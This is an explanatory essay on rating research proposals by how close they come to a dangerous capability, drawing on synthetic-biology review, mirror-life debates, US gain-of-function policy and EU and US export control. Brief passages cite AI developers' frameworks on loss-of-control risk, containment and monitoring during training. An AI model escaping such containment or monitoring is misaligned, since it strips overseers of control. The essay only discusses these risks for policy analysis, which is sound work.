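# Rating research projects by how far they sit from a dangerous capability

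## What it means to rate research by its distance from a dangerous capability

A reviewer can usually approve a research proposal, approve it with safeguards, or reject it. If the results could help somebody make a weapon, worsen a disease or build an AI system that escapes human control, the decision depends largely on how close the project would come to that outcome. A distance rating describes this closeness as a grade, based on how much would still have to happen before the project's results yielded a particular dangerous ability, called the end capability. Funders, universities, governments and AI companies all make such judgements, often under other names and on scales that do not match.

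For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), researchers at Stanford University and the iGEM Foundation asked experienced reviewers and students to assess four real projects, much as a review committee would. The projects came from iGEM, a yearly competition in which student teams engineer living organisms for new purposes. Participants read a packet of four to eight pages on each project, condensed from the team's own safety assessment form. They considered how somebody might misuse the results, how likely and how harmful that would be, and what good the project might do. They then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5 and judged how necessary each of eight possible safeguards was, such as closer monitoring by the competition's leaders, on a four-point scale from "not necessary" to "the team should not continue without this strategy". Participants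 had to rely on their own judgment because no US rule would have required a review of these projects, none of which involved an organism, toxin or type of result on the government's lists.

### What reviewers rate

The raters judged a project, which is a plan of work with people, methods and expected results. Judging it is difficult mostly because the results do not exist yet, or exist only in part. A finished item, such as a sensor or an engine, is easier to judge because an export-control officer can measure it and compare the figures with a list.

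Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's staff estimate how likely a trained AI model is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, for dangers that include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They draw on tests of the model, outside research and what happened after earlier models were released. Someone reviewing a proposal to train such a model has only the outside research and the record of earlier models, because there is no model to test yet.

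The rating applies to a single project rather than a whole field. A hospital study that counts infections with a dangerous virus belongs to a worrying field but brings nobody closer to a weapon. The iGEM study also asked its participants what share of all current synthetic biology research could lend itself to serious misuse, but no answer would help a committee judge a particular proposal. Because some assessment forms address whole technologies, the researchers based theirs on US government guidance written for institutions that review single projects.

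### Who rates, and when

The investigator normally rates a project before others review it. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), for instance, the question can pass from the investigator to a committee at the institution, then to the funding agency and a national review body. The investigator knows the experiment best, but the first rating is not necessarily the most reliable. The World Health Organization (WHO) warns in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work could be used to cause harm. If the investigator reports nothing, later reviewers may have little reason to examine the project.

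A rating before funding can prevent the work altogether, but it is based on the least information. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, points out that work not intended to make a virus more harmful or more transmissible could still do so. A project may therefore move closer to a dangerous capability after it is funded, and only a review during the work will catch the change.

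AI companies have begun to treat training in the same way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also varies the safeguards by stage, with containment while researchers are developing a model, tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use it, and protection against misuse once the public has access.

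Publication is a reviewer's last chance to act. By then at least one laboratory has the result, and reviewers can only decide how much of it others should learn. Many journal editors assess manuscripts for possible misuse, but WHO notes that they do so voluntarily and unevenly, and that no international standard exists for weighing the risks of such research against its benefits.

### The basic terms

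A rating of how close a project is to a dangerous capability means little until the reviewer names the capability. For example, a project that trains a drone to recognise vehicles from the air is close to automatic target recognition, much further from a weapon that picks and attacks targets without a human decision, and of no use for spreading a disease. If a reviewer reports only that the project is "moderately close to danger", a colleague can't check the claim without knowing which capability the reviewer had in mind.

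WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines dual-use research as peaceful and beneficial research that could produce knowledge, methods or products that somebody could intentionally misuse to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. This definition covers a great deal of ordinary biology, so policymakers use a narrower class, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which was the official US label until July 2026. It covers research that people could misapply to do harm "with no, or only minor, modification". That criterion is already a coarse distance rating with two grades, since it classes research as of concern or not by whether little work remains before someone could use it to do harm.

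Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Taken literally, the term includes engineering bacteria to make human insulin for diabetics, and the Congressional Research Service adds that organisms often gain functions through natural mutation. Public argument over the term began in 2011 with two projects on H5N1 bird flu. US policy has since used it mainly for a small part of this research, the work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The danger depends on which organism gains which property, so a reviewer can't rate a project from the label alone.

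A technology's progress is usually measured by its technology readiness level (TRL), on a scale from 1 to 9. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974, and the agency moved to nine in the 1990s. Aalto University's guide *Technology Readiness Level (TRL)* follows a solar technology up the scale. At level 1, researchers in a laboratory discover a material with unusual electrical properties. By level 5, they have built a small solar cell from it and are testing it under simulated outdoor light and temperatures. At level 9, the panels have been shown to work on homes and industrial sites. EU export control uses the scale to help separate basic research from work that may need a licence.

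A TRL tracks progress towards the product that a technology's developers intend, and the dangerous use may be a different one. For some machines, the TRL still works roughly as a distance rating, with level 9 as arrival at the dangerous capability. But a technology can also reach level 9 without being dangerous, as solar panels have. An altered virus may already be a hazard at the first successful laboratory result, because it can copy itself without a factory.

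The level also applies to the new idea, not to the ability it serves. NASA gives the example of the fuel cell that powered the space shuttle. The cell was at level 9, but a proposal for a major improvement to it would have started again at level 1. A proposal to improve a weapon already in service would also start at level 1, even though the end capability already exists.

The levels also don't correspond to any fixed amount of time. NASA took about seven years to bring saw-toothed nozzle edges, which reduce jet engine noise, from basic concept to commercial aircraft. The manager of one of NASA's aviation projects called that rise "almost meteoric".

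### Distance and risk

WHO's glossary defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, and says it becomes a risk only when someone takes its likelihood and consequences into account. *Dual-use decision making* (Evans, 2015) describes the conventional account of dual-use potential similarly, as the size of the possible harms and benefits multiplied by their likelihood. A project's distance from a dangerous capability affects only the likelihood, and does not fully determine it. Two projects may each be one step short of the same capability, but any graduate student could complete the step remaining in one, while specialists have failed for years at the step remaining in the other.

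Severity can easily outweigh distance. Suppose a near project has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to an accident that kills 100 people, and a distant one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a pandemic that kills 10 million. The expected deaths are 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the near project and 0.00001 × 10,000,000 = 100 for the distant one. These figures are invented, but a real case follows the same pattern.

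Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life whose molecules would all have the opposite handedness to those of natural organisms, as a left glove has to a right. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) report expert estimates that it could be created within the next few decades, which would put most present work far from the end capability. They nevertheless want governments to act now, because mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They also see few reliable warning signs on the way, so a funder who waits until research is close to creating mirror life might recognize that point too late.

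The early steps, however, are useful in themselves. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a September 2025 workshop at which speakers saw large benefits and few risks in single mirror molecules, for instance as stable drugs. They disagreed about how serious the threat from whole mirror cells is, and one thought that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating one. Another asked for unambiguous technical milestones at which work would stop while people weighed the evidence. That proposal seems sounder than either banning the chemistry or ignoring where it could lead. Reviewers can use the distance rating to see when a project is approaching a milestone, and the more severe the end capability, the earlier that milestone should come.

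Risk also includes factors that a distance rating deliberately omits, such as intent. Proposals describe good intentions, nearly always sincerely, but the intentions that matter most are those of people who will read the results later. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) gives the example of digital contact tracing, which developers built to support public health during COVID-19 and which soon raised worries about long-term surveillance. Evans makes a related objection to the conventional account of risk, arguing that multiplying harm by likelihood neglects the social setting in which people take up science.

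The distance rating also leaves out safeguards. Better locks and stricter access to data lower the risk by making theft less likely, but they don't change the number of steps from the result to the end capability. The rating leaves out benefit too, and disputes about benefit are often about alternatives. Supporters of gain-of-function work on viruses expect it to help with vaccines and surveillance. The Congressional Research Service reports that some critics would allow it for potential pandemic pathogens only where no safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. A reviewer could accept or reject that condition without changing the distance rating.

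### Why reviewers use distance at all

Reviewers have little data with which to estimate a project's risk directly. The harms in question are rare, and any that occur come long after the reviewers' decision. Even for laboratory accidents, which are much more common than deliberate attacks, the Congressional Research Service found that reporting duties vary between institutions, that some incidents are recorded only in the institution's own files, and that no single repository collects the rest. Some researchers conclude that a risk-benefit assessment is unlikely to settle reliably whether gain-of-function research is worth its dangers, because data are missing, the assessment has to make assumptions about future events, and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Others reply that assessors in other sciences routinely work with incomplete data. They are right that a rough estimate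 can be better than none, but a committee would still need a way to arrive at one.

A reviewer can see from a proposal which organism or model the team will use, what it will change, what it expects to have at the end, and how much of that it will publish. The reviewer can then work out what someone with bad intentions would still have to do. This is easier than guessing the probability of a pandemic, and a second reviewer can check the reasoning step by step. It is still a forecast, because it depends on what other laboratories will achieve in the meantime and on results the team does not yet know.

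### Missed hazards and false alarms

A reviewer can miss a hazard by rating a project as distant from a dangerous capability when it is near, or raise a false alarm by rating it as near when it is distant. With a given amount of information, a committee can make one error rarer only by making the other more common, so it has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed hazard.

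Let *p* be the reviewer's probability that the project is near a dangerous capability, *M* the harm from a missed hazard and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Letting the project go ahead has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and stopping it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Stopping therefore does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed hazard would do 99 times the harm of a false alarm, the reviewer should stop any project with more than a 1 per cent chance of being near. For an end capability as severe as mirror life, the threshold is so low that the rule would stop nearly everything, including harmless chemistry. Safeguards are useful here because they can remove much of the danger while doing less harm than a refusal.

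The formula adds up harms that fall on different people. When reviewers miss a hazard, an accident or an attack can harm anyone who could catch the disease, and hardly any of those people had a part in the decision. A false alarm first harms the investigator, who loses a grant or months of work, and then the public, because treatments arrive late or never. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports infectious-disease experts' warning that the US restrictions of July 2026 could weaken preparedness for outbreaks by limiting carefully regulated research. Some researchers argued that earlier US rules overlooked research of concern while also discouraging valuable work and taking too much time.

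With AI, many of the false alarms hurt ordinary users. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* concedes that restrictions on what AI systems can do, or on who may use them, risk reducing legitimate use more than they reduce misuse. It defends such restrictions when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and a targeted restriction is available.

An investigator who loses a grant knows about it and can appeal. But patients who would have benefited from a project that a committee wrongly stopped will probably never know, and neither will people who were spared an outbreak because a committee correctly refused a project.

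## What goes into the rating: steps, odds, time and contribution

Two reviewers can agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about whether it is near a dangerous capability, for example if one counts the experiments left to do and the other considers how many years they will take. Rating scales mix at least five quantities: the steps remaining, the modification the result would need, the probability that the project yields the capability, the time until it could, and the skill or money someone would still need to misuse the result. Any one of these can rank two projects differently from the others, though they are usually correlated, which makes a single word like "near" seem to cover them all.

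### Five quantities in one word

Because steps differ so much in difficulty, a count of them can make the nearer project look like the more distant one. Suppose a laboratory had made every molecule of the simplest bacterium in mirror-image form. Only assembly would remain. Yet nobody knows how to assemble a self-replicating cell even from ordinary parts taken from living organisms, as Zhu (2025) points out in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* Another project might leave six steps, all routine for a commercial laboratory. It has more steps to go and is nearer in time, skill and odds. (Counting the citations between a paper and a later patent has the same weakness.)

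Modification covers only changes to the result itself and leaves out everything else an abuser would need. On modification alone, a published recipe for one mirror enzyme is nearer to a dangerous capability than a mirror bacterium engineered so that it cannot live outside the laboratory. The enzyme could be used in a mirror cell unchanged, while somebody would have to remove the bacterium's safeguards. On every other quantity, the bacterium is far nearer. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) judge in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, the original warning by 38 scientists, that removing the safeguards would be "comparatively straightforward" once a contained organism existed.

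The probability that a project yields the capability depends on how likely the experiment is to work. If a team succeeded in converting an ordinary bacterium into a mirror one, piece by piece, no steps would remain, but Zhu finds too little evidence that this is feasible. A project with a nine in ten chance of ending one routine step short of a hazard would leave more to do, but it is much more likely to succeed. Reviewers find these odds hard to judge. Greene and Casagrande (2022) write in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* that results are extremely difficult to anticipate, and that this causes some of the problems with US review rules. The US government's July 2026 policy requires only a coarse judgement. A project has "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which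 excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

Time depends on what other people do. Even if every step is equally hard, a project four steps short of a capability in a crowded, well-funded field may get there before a project two steps short in a field that everyone else has left. This is one reason estimates for mirror life differ so much. Adamala and colleagues put it at least a decade away. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives 10 to 30 years, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50, depending on how many steps turn out to be hard. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who had signed the warning, said "less than a year" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), because somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could start from what scientists had already published. Part of the gap may reflect how much work would remain after that start.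 More than a year later, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) still described such organisms as strictly hypothetical.

Skill and money determine who could complete the remaining work. In an interview published by Stanford University (2024), the bioengineer Drew Endy estimated that attempting to make a mirror cell would cost about $500 million. He would not say outright whether that made it a distant prospect, but he wanted people to discuss it before anyone organised such an effort. One project might remove a step but leave the cost at $490 million, while another might remove no step but cut the cost to $5 million. A count of steps would show only the first bringing the capability nearer, but the second would let thousands more groups afford the attempt. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that continued progress could lower cost and complexity and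 so widen the range of actors who might try.

### A capability with four components

All five quantities describe how far away the end capability still is once a project has finished. A funder also needs to know the project's marginal contribution, which is how much it changes the chance of reaching that capability, or the date, compared with not doing the project.

Suppose a capability needs four components and cannot exist without all of them. Reviewers judge that the chances of each becoming available within, say, ten years are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. If the components are independent, the chance of having all four is

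0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0576.

One team proposes to improve the component that already works well, raising its chance from 0.9 to 0.95. This would raise the total from 0.0576 to 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0608. Another team proposes to work on the bottleneck and expects to raise its chance from 0.1 to 0.4. This would raise the total to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2304. The first project adds 0.0032 and the second adds 0.1728, which is 54 times as much.

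The polishing project may still look nearer to the finished capability. Its team can show a working prototype, and its technology readiness level would be high. The bottleneck team has an early idea that will probably fail. A reviewer who rates the maturity of the work, or how much of the component is already done, will therefore put the two projects in the wrong order.

The probabilities are guesses, but the ranking doesn't depend on most of them. Polishing multiplies the total probability by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, and the bottleneck project multiplies it by 4, whatever the chances of the remaining components. Reviewers can therefore agree on which project matters more without agreeing on those chances. The weakest component also limits the total, which would be only 0.1 even if the other three were certain. AI developers can reason the same way when they test a dangerous ability one component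 task at a time.

Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, apply this kind of reasoning to mirror life. They propose five possible barriers on the way to it:

- building an ordinary ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, from scratch
- building a mirror ribosome
- enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall
- making a mirror cell that cannot reproduce even in the laboratory
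- making one that can reproduce only under tightly controlled conditions

They decline to call for any particular line, but suggest that the mirror ribosome could serve as the prohibited step for now. Without one there can be no viable mirror cell, so in their view work on the other mirror parts could continue safely, and nobody could build one without noticing. The model supports that suggestion, except that progress on the other parts makes a later advance on the bottleneck more dangerous. If the other three components became certain while everyone avoided the bottleneck, a later project that raised the bottleneck from 0.1 to 0.4 would add 0.3 to the total instead of 0.1728.

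Marginal contribution also depends on what would happen without the project. If a rival laboratory would have brought the bottleneck to 0.35 anyway, the project adds only 0.2304 − 0.2016 = 0.0288, and its main effect may be to make the capability arrive sooner. Applicants like this argument, and it is sometimes sound. But if two laboratories would each succeed alone, both can truthfully say that withdrawing would change nothing, even though the capability would not exist if both withdrew. A committee that accepts the argument from both approves the capability without holding either laboratory responsible for it.

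### Dependence and alternative routes

Components are rarely independent. One advance in chemical synthesis might supply several of them, and then multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a total. If the three easier components are always available whenever the bottleneck is solved, the total is 0.1, the bottleneck's own probability, and improving an easy component does not raise it. Dependence can also lower the total, which would be zero if the bottleneck could be solved only under conditions in which another component fails.

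A project on one component may also improve others. If solving the bottleneck also raised the two componentsOf 0.8 to 0.95 each, the total would reach 0.3249 instead of 0.2304. Researchers disagree about how much a mirror ribosome would help with other components. Zhu, whose group has been trying to make a highly simplified one since 2016, expects it to produce only short peptides and small proteins of perhaps 300 amino acids. At the National Academies workshop on mirror biology, one participant asked how steep the slope would be after a mirror ribosome, since large hurdles might remain. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, suggested at the workshop that it might be a red line, because it could lead to a self-copying, cell-free protein-making system that somebody could then place inside a membrane.

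An alternative route changes the calculation more. Suppose a second route to the capability needs none of the four components and has an independent 0.2 chance of succeeding. The capability fails to appear only if both routes fail, so the chance that it appears is 1 − (1 − 0.0576) × (1 − 0.2), or about 0.246.

| Assumption | Neither project | Polishing only | Bottleneck project only |
|---|---|---|---|
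| Independent components, one route | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.230 |
| Easier components always present when the bottleneck is | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Independent components, plus a second route at 0.2 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.384 |

The bottleneck project contributes less when the second route is open, about 0.138, and blocking the bottleneck entirely would still leave a 0.2 chance of reaching the capability. A project that raised the second route from 0.2 to 0.4 would contribute about 0.188 without affecting any of the four components, so a reviewer who checked only those components would rate it as irrelevant. For mirror life, the stepwise conversion of an ordinary bacterium would be such a second route. Adamala and colleagues consider it plausible, while Zhu does not think the evidence supports it. The value of guarding the chemical route therefore depends partly on whether the conversion is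 feasible, which remains unsettled.

### How distant projects add up to a near one

The warning about mirror life rests on two lines of research that began for separate reasons. Chemists make mirror proteins and nucleic acids, mostly in the hope of developing stable drugs. Some biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues argue that once somebody can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic components and make those components in mirror form, the same method would produce a mirror bacterium.

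If two of the model's four components are bottlenecks at 0.1 and the other two stay at 0.8, the total is 0.0064. Two projects that each raise a different bottleneck to 0.5 would bring the total to 0.032 separately and 0.16 together. A committee that refuses any project that would push the total above 0.05 would approve both if it considered each against the world as it stands, and the combined result would be more than three times its limit.

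The committee could avoid this by updating its estimates after every approval, but then the first project it reviewed would appear to add 0.0256 and the second 0.128, although the two are equally important. Assessing them together would be fairer and probably safer. In practice, though, they are likely to go to different committees, in different countries and years, and a reviewer of mirror peptides has no particular reason to follow progress on synthetic cells.

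Reviewers also cannot count on the scientists to see the combination. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a University of Minnesota biologist who had worked on mirror cells recalls solving one "corner" of the puzzle, which was synthesizing mirror molecules for use in a future cell. The biologist recalls lacking the training to consider ecology or human health. The biologist also did biosafety work but missed the warning signs until other specialists presented the evidence.

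The US policy of July 2026 also fails to cover such combinations. It requires institutions and agencies to evaluate each proposal against a list of dangerous outcomes, and neither a mirror peptide nor an ordinary synthetic cell would normally meet the definition. Researchers must halt a project if its "context" changes in a way that raises the risk, but this applies only to projects that the national review body has already examined. Finding combinations is a separate job, for which somebody has to list the components, track progress on each and notice when two are about to be combined. According to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror*, the research organisation RAND has begun something similar for mirror life, assessing milestones in neighbouring technologies that might inadvertently help to create it.

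### Mirror organisms and the case for early restraint

Funders did not always see mirror cells as a hazard. Scientists warned in 1992 that such organisms would resist attack from normal life, but in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build them. Several signatories of the 2024 warning had once had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most of the group were at first sceptical of the danger.

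They asked for restraint at least ten years early because they doubted that anything would work later. Many bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version might well find food outside the laboratory, where few predators could attack it. Engineers could make the organism depend on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops would protect a few places at best, since nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The benefits looked small by comparison, because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Evans and colleagues add that late barriers are difficult to hold once scientists and companies have invested in getting past them.

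Adamala and colleagues recommended that funders refuse any project whose goal is a mirror bacterium, and that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They wanted governments to consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. They opposed new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs and research, and wanted most synthetic-cell work to continue. They aimed to ensure that anyone trying to make a mirror bacterium would still face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. A UK roundtable recorded by the Government Office for Science (2025) drew a similar line between mirror components and anything capable of replicating itself.

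In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Ellington objected to the warning about mirror bacteria. He expected them to compete badly in nature, and compared the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. That comparison would fit a ban on mirror chemistry, which the warning did not propose. His point about competition is harder to dismiss, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. A speaker at the National Academies workshop said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Simulations described in *Danger in the mirror* suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence on immune evasion is weaker. Researchers could test some of this with mirror molecules alone, which seems better than arguing at length, since a modest grant might narrow the question.

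Zhu's objection is the most detailed. A mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of components, some of which biologists have not yet characterised. His group spent nearly four years making a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. He thinks a moratorium to prevent such a distant danger would justify similar rules across chemistry, physics and computer science, and could deprive patients of useful drugs. He proposes waiting until someone assembles the first self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from biological parts, and believes there would still be time to regulate after that.

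Zhu is probably right about the present distance, and he knows the chemistry as well as anyone, though he also has a stake in its continuing. His checkpoint is less convincing because it covers only one bottleneck, while work on the other, mirror chemistry, can continue. If building the ordinary cell took twenty years, the mirror parts might be nearly ready by then, and the interval he relies on would be short. A second checkpoint on the mirror side would make his plan safer, and the mirror ribosome is the obvious candidate. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists already regard it as a red line. Zhu would regret the loss, since he expects a mirror ribosome to speed up drug discovery considerably.

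Church signed the warning but doubts that a moratorium would work, because "only the good guys" would sign up. He would rather track purchases of the materials. A RAND scientist replying to Evans and colleagues shares this worry but argues that legitimate laboratories should not do the expensive foundational research that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do themselves, even if some useful science is lost. At Endy's figure of $500 million, the RAND argument looks stronger. It would weaken as costs fell, and purchase tracking would then matter more.

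The US government has since settled the narrowest part of the dispute. Its July 2026 policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and the first outcome it lists is "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent". A footnote adds, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." The ban covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. A proposal to create a mirror organism is therefore ineligible however many decades away success may be, and reviewers don't have to estimate the distance. They still have to estimate it for precursor work with another stated purpose. The policy doesn't mention the mirror ribosome, and a reviewer who considered one mirror-ribosome project on its own would probably find a mirror organism too unlikely a result for the ban to apply.

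## Export control: technology readiness and the test of required knowledge

Export-control officers avoid much of this estimating because they compare a result with a published list. EU law requires a licence to send a listed dual-use item out of the Union, and an item can be knowledge as well as a machine or a chemical. A researcher can therefore become an exporter by emailing a design to a colleague in Brazil, explaining it over the phone or putting it online.

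*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding advice for universities and research institutes, treats exporting knowledge as more serious than exporting goods. Somebody who obtains a controlled machine may manage to copy parts of it, but somebody who learns how to develop or produce it can make as many as they want, and the exporter can almost never get the knowledge back. Before sharing a result, a researcher has to ask whether the good it concerns is on the control list, whether the result contains the knowledge "required" to make that good perform at the listed level, and whether the law nevertheless exempts that knowledge.

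### Is the item on the list?

The EU list, Annex I, has ten categories, and the EU updates it every year. The code 9A012.a, for example, covers complete drones that meet certain technical specifications. Whether an entry applies depends only on technical characteristics, not on the researcher's motives, the source of the money, the partners or the civilian purpose of the work. The end-use and the people involved matter a great deal later, when an authority decides whether to grant a licence. A distance rating should likewise judge intent separately from the technical facts.

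A list can include only dangers that somebody has already described. One entry covers coronaviruses related to the virus that causes SARS. In its September 2021 advice, the Commission noted that experts considered the virus that causes COVID-19 genetically distinct enough to fall outside this entry. National authorities can fill such gaps with "catch-all" controls, which let them require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect a connection with, for instance, a programme to build weapons of mass destruction. These controls usually concern items close to the listed limits and, unlike the list, depend on somebody becoming suspicious.

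### Does the document contain the required knowledge?

A paper about a listed good may not need a licence. For most of the list, EU law controls only the information that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The Commission illustrates this with the analogue-to-digital converter, a chip that turns a continuous signal, such as a radio wave, into numbers. One entry in the 2020 version of the list covered converters that have a resolution of at least 16 bits (65,536 signal levels) and take more than 65 million samples a second.

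A document contains the required knowledge only if it explains how to make a converter that both reaches 16 bits and exceeds 65 million samples a second. This entry therefore requires no licence for a document that explains how to exceed that speed but not how to reach 16 bits, or for a manual on producing slower 16-bit converters.

This makes engineering sense because a faster converter chip has less time to settle on an accurate value. The hardest part is often achieving speed and precision together, so somebody who held the two uncontrolled documents might still be unable to build the controlled chip. But for some goods, improving one performance figure does not make another harder to achieve. Two unlicensed papers on such a good could together contain everything needed to make it, much as mirror chemistry and synthetic-cell research could together make a mirror bacterium possible.

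The test also doesn't measure how much a project contributes. Suppose one team takes a 16-bit converter from 10 million samples a second to 60 million, and another takes one from 64 million to 66 million. The first team has done far more for the technology, yet its method still produces an unlisted chip. The second team would need a licence to export a full account of its design, unless a release applied. An exporter could use this result to decide whether to apply for a licence, but a reviewer would learn little from it about which project brought the end capability closer.

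The Commission applies the same test to maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Researchers can describe the listed type of steel as long as they don't give details of how to make it. They can also review production methods already public, or report a new process whose steel falls short of the listed strength. A new process whose steel reaches that strength is controlled, unless it is basic science or already public. The rule for nuclear goods is stricter, since it covers any specific information "directly associated" with them. Knowledge that meets the test remains controlled even when it is used in a harmless product, so a team could not exempt its 66-million-sample method by using it in a hospital scanner.

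Most papers contain little knowledge of this kind. The Commission does not regard block diagrams, brochures, performance data or general descriptions of a process as specific enough, and it expects that usually only a few passages of a publication will need a licence. In one of its examples, a researcher wants to publish controlled knowledge about signal analysers in an American journal. A general authorisation covers exports of that knowledge to the United States, but the researcher can't use it because people in other countries will also be able to read the article. The Commission advises the researcher, before applying for an individual licence, to ask the national authority whether cutting, changing or restricting access to the passages would solve the problem.

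### Does a release apply?

Of the three exemptions for listed technology, one covers the minimum information needed for a patent application, except for nuclear technology, and another covers knowledge already in the public domain. Knowledge that someone only plans to publish is not yet in the public domain. An author who releases controlled knowledge without a licence may be breaking the law, but anyone who later cites the published article is not responsible for that breach.

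The remaining release is for basic scientific research, which EU law defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Because that is hard to apply to a real project, the Commission offers two indicators. One is the technology readiness level, the nine-step scale of maturity:

| Readiness level of the research | Does its output count as basic scientific research? |
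|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Generally yes |
| 3 and 4 | Decided case by case |
| Above 4 | No |

The other indicator is industry funding. A company that pays for research is more likely to want a product from it, and its contract often lets it comment on papers before publication or claim exclusive use of the results for a time. Some companies fund fundamental work without conditions, and the release may still apply to that work if the readiness level is low enough. The Commission adds that neither indicator is decisive, so the institution has to judge each case and consult the national authority where appropriate.

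Suppose a university team has built a laboratory chip that takes 80 million 16-bit samples a second. The chip is on the export control list, and the team's draft paper, none of which is public yet, explains how to meet both conditions for listing. The work is at readiness level 3, where researchers show experimentally that an idea works, so release from control is possible but uncertain. A sponsor's right to delay the paper would count against release. If the team had also tested the chip under realistic conditions, at level 5, it would have to apply for a licence or cut the explanation from the paper.

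The release has two limits that matter if the rule is used for funding decisions. It covers only technology, so a prototype or a culture of a listed virus still needs a licence, however basic the science. It also applies only to existing research output, so a proposal for basic science gets no release in advance. The Commission recommends that institutions screen sensitive projects again during the work and at the end.

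### The American test: freedom to publish

US rules also protect basic science, but they hardly consider maturity. Under the fundamental research exclusion, results that researchers intend to publish fall outside most export controls, provided that the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. Applied research qualifies as well as basic research. The two systems can therefore treat the same listed technology in opposite ways:

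| Result | EU guidance | US exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, free to publish | Generally released | Excluded from control |
| Level 2, but the sponsor can keep it secret | Possibly released; the funding counts against it | Not excluded |
| Level 6, free to publish | Not released as basic research | Excluded from control |
| Level 6, but the sponsor can keep it secret | Not released | Not excluded |

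The American rule grew out of a Cold War dispute over whether the Soviet Union was exploiting US university research. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in Physics Today, dates the dispute from the Bucy report of 1976, in which advisers urged the Defense Department to guard know-how more closely than finished products. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, responded with *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

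The panel wanted most university research to be free of restrictions and a small part to be classified. Between them it saw "gray areas", in which limited controls might be reasonable. Research belonged there only if it met all of these criteria:

- the technology was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques
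- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term
- the United States was the only source of the information, or any other sources were friendly nations with equally secure controls

Even then, the panel would only have barred nationals of certain countries from working directly on the project and given the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript. The university would have kept the right to publish.

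These criteria are a better distance rating than the EU's cut-offs. A result at level 1 can meet the criterion on speed if its field turns discoveries into equipment quickly, whereas the readiness rule would generally release it. (How quickly that usually happens was in dispute after Project Hindsight, a Defense Department study that traced weapons back to earlier research.) The criterion on other sources takes account of marginal contribution, since controlling a result achieves little if a rival can get it elsewhere. But applying the criteria takes much more judgement than assigning a number from 1 to 9. A reviewer would have to know the state of foreign laboratories and the needs of a foreign army, and few university committees know either.

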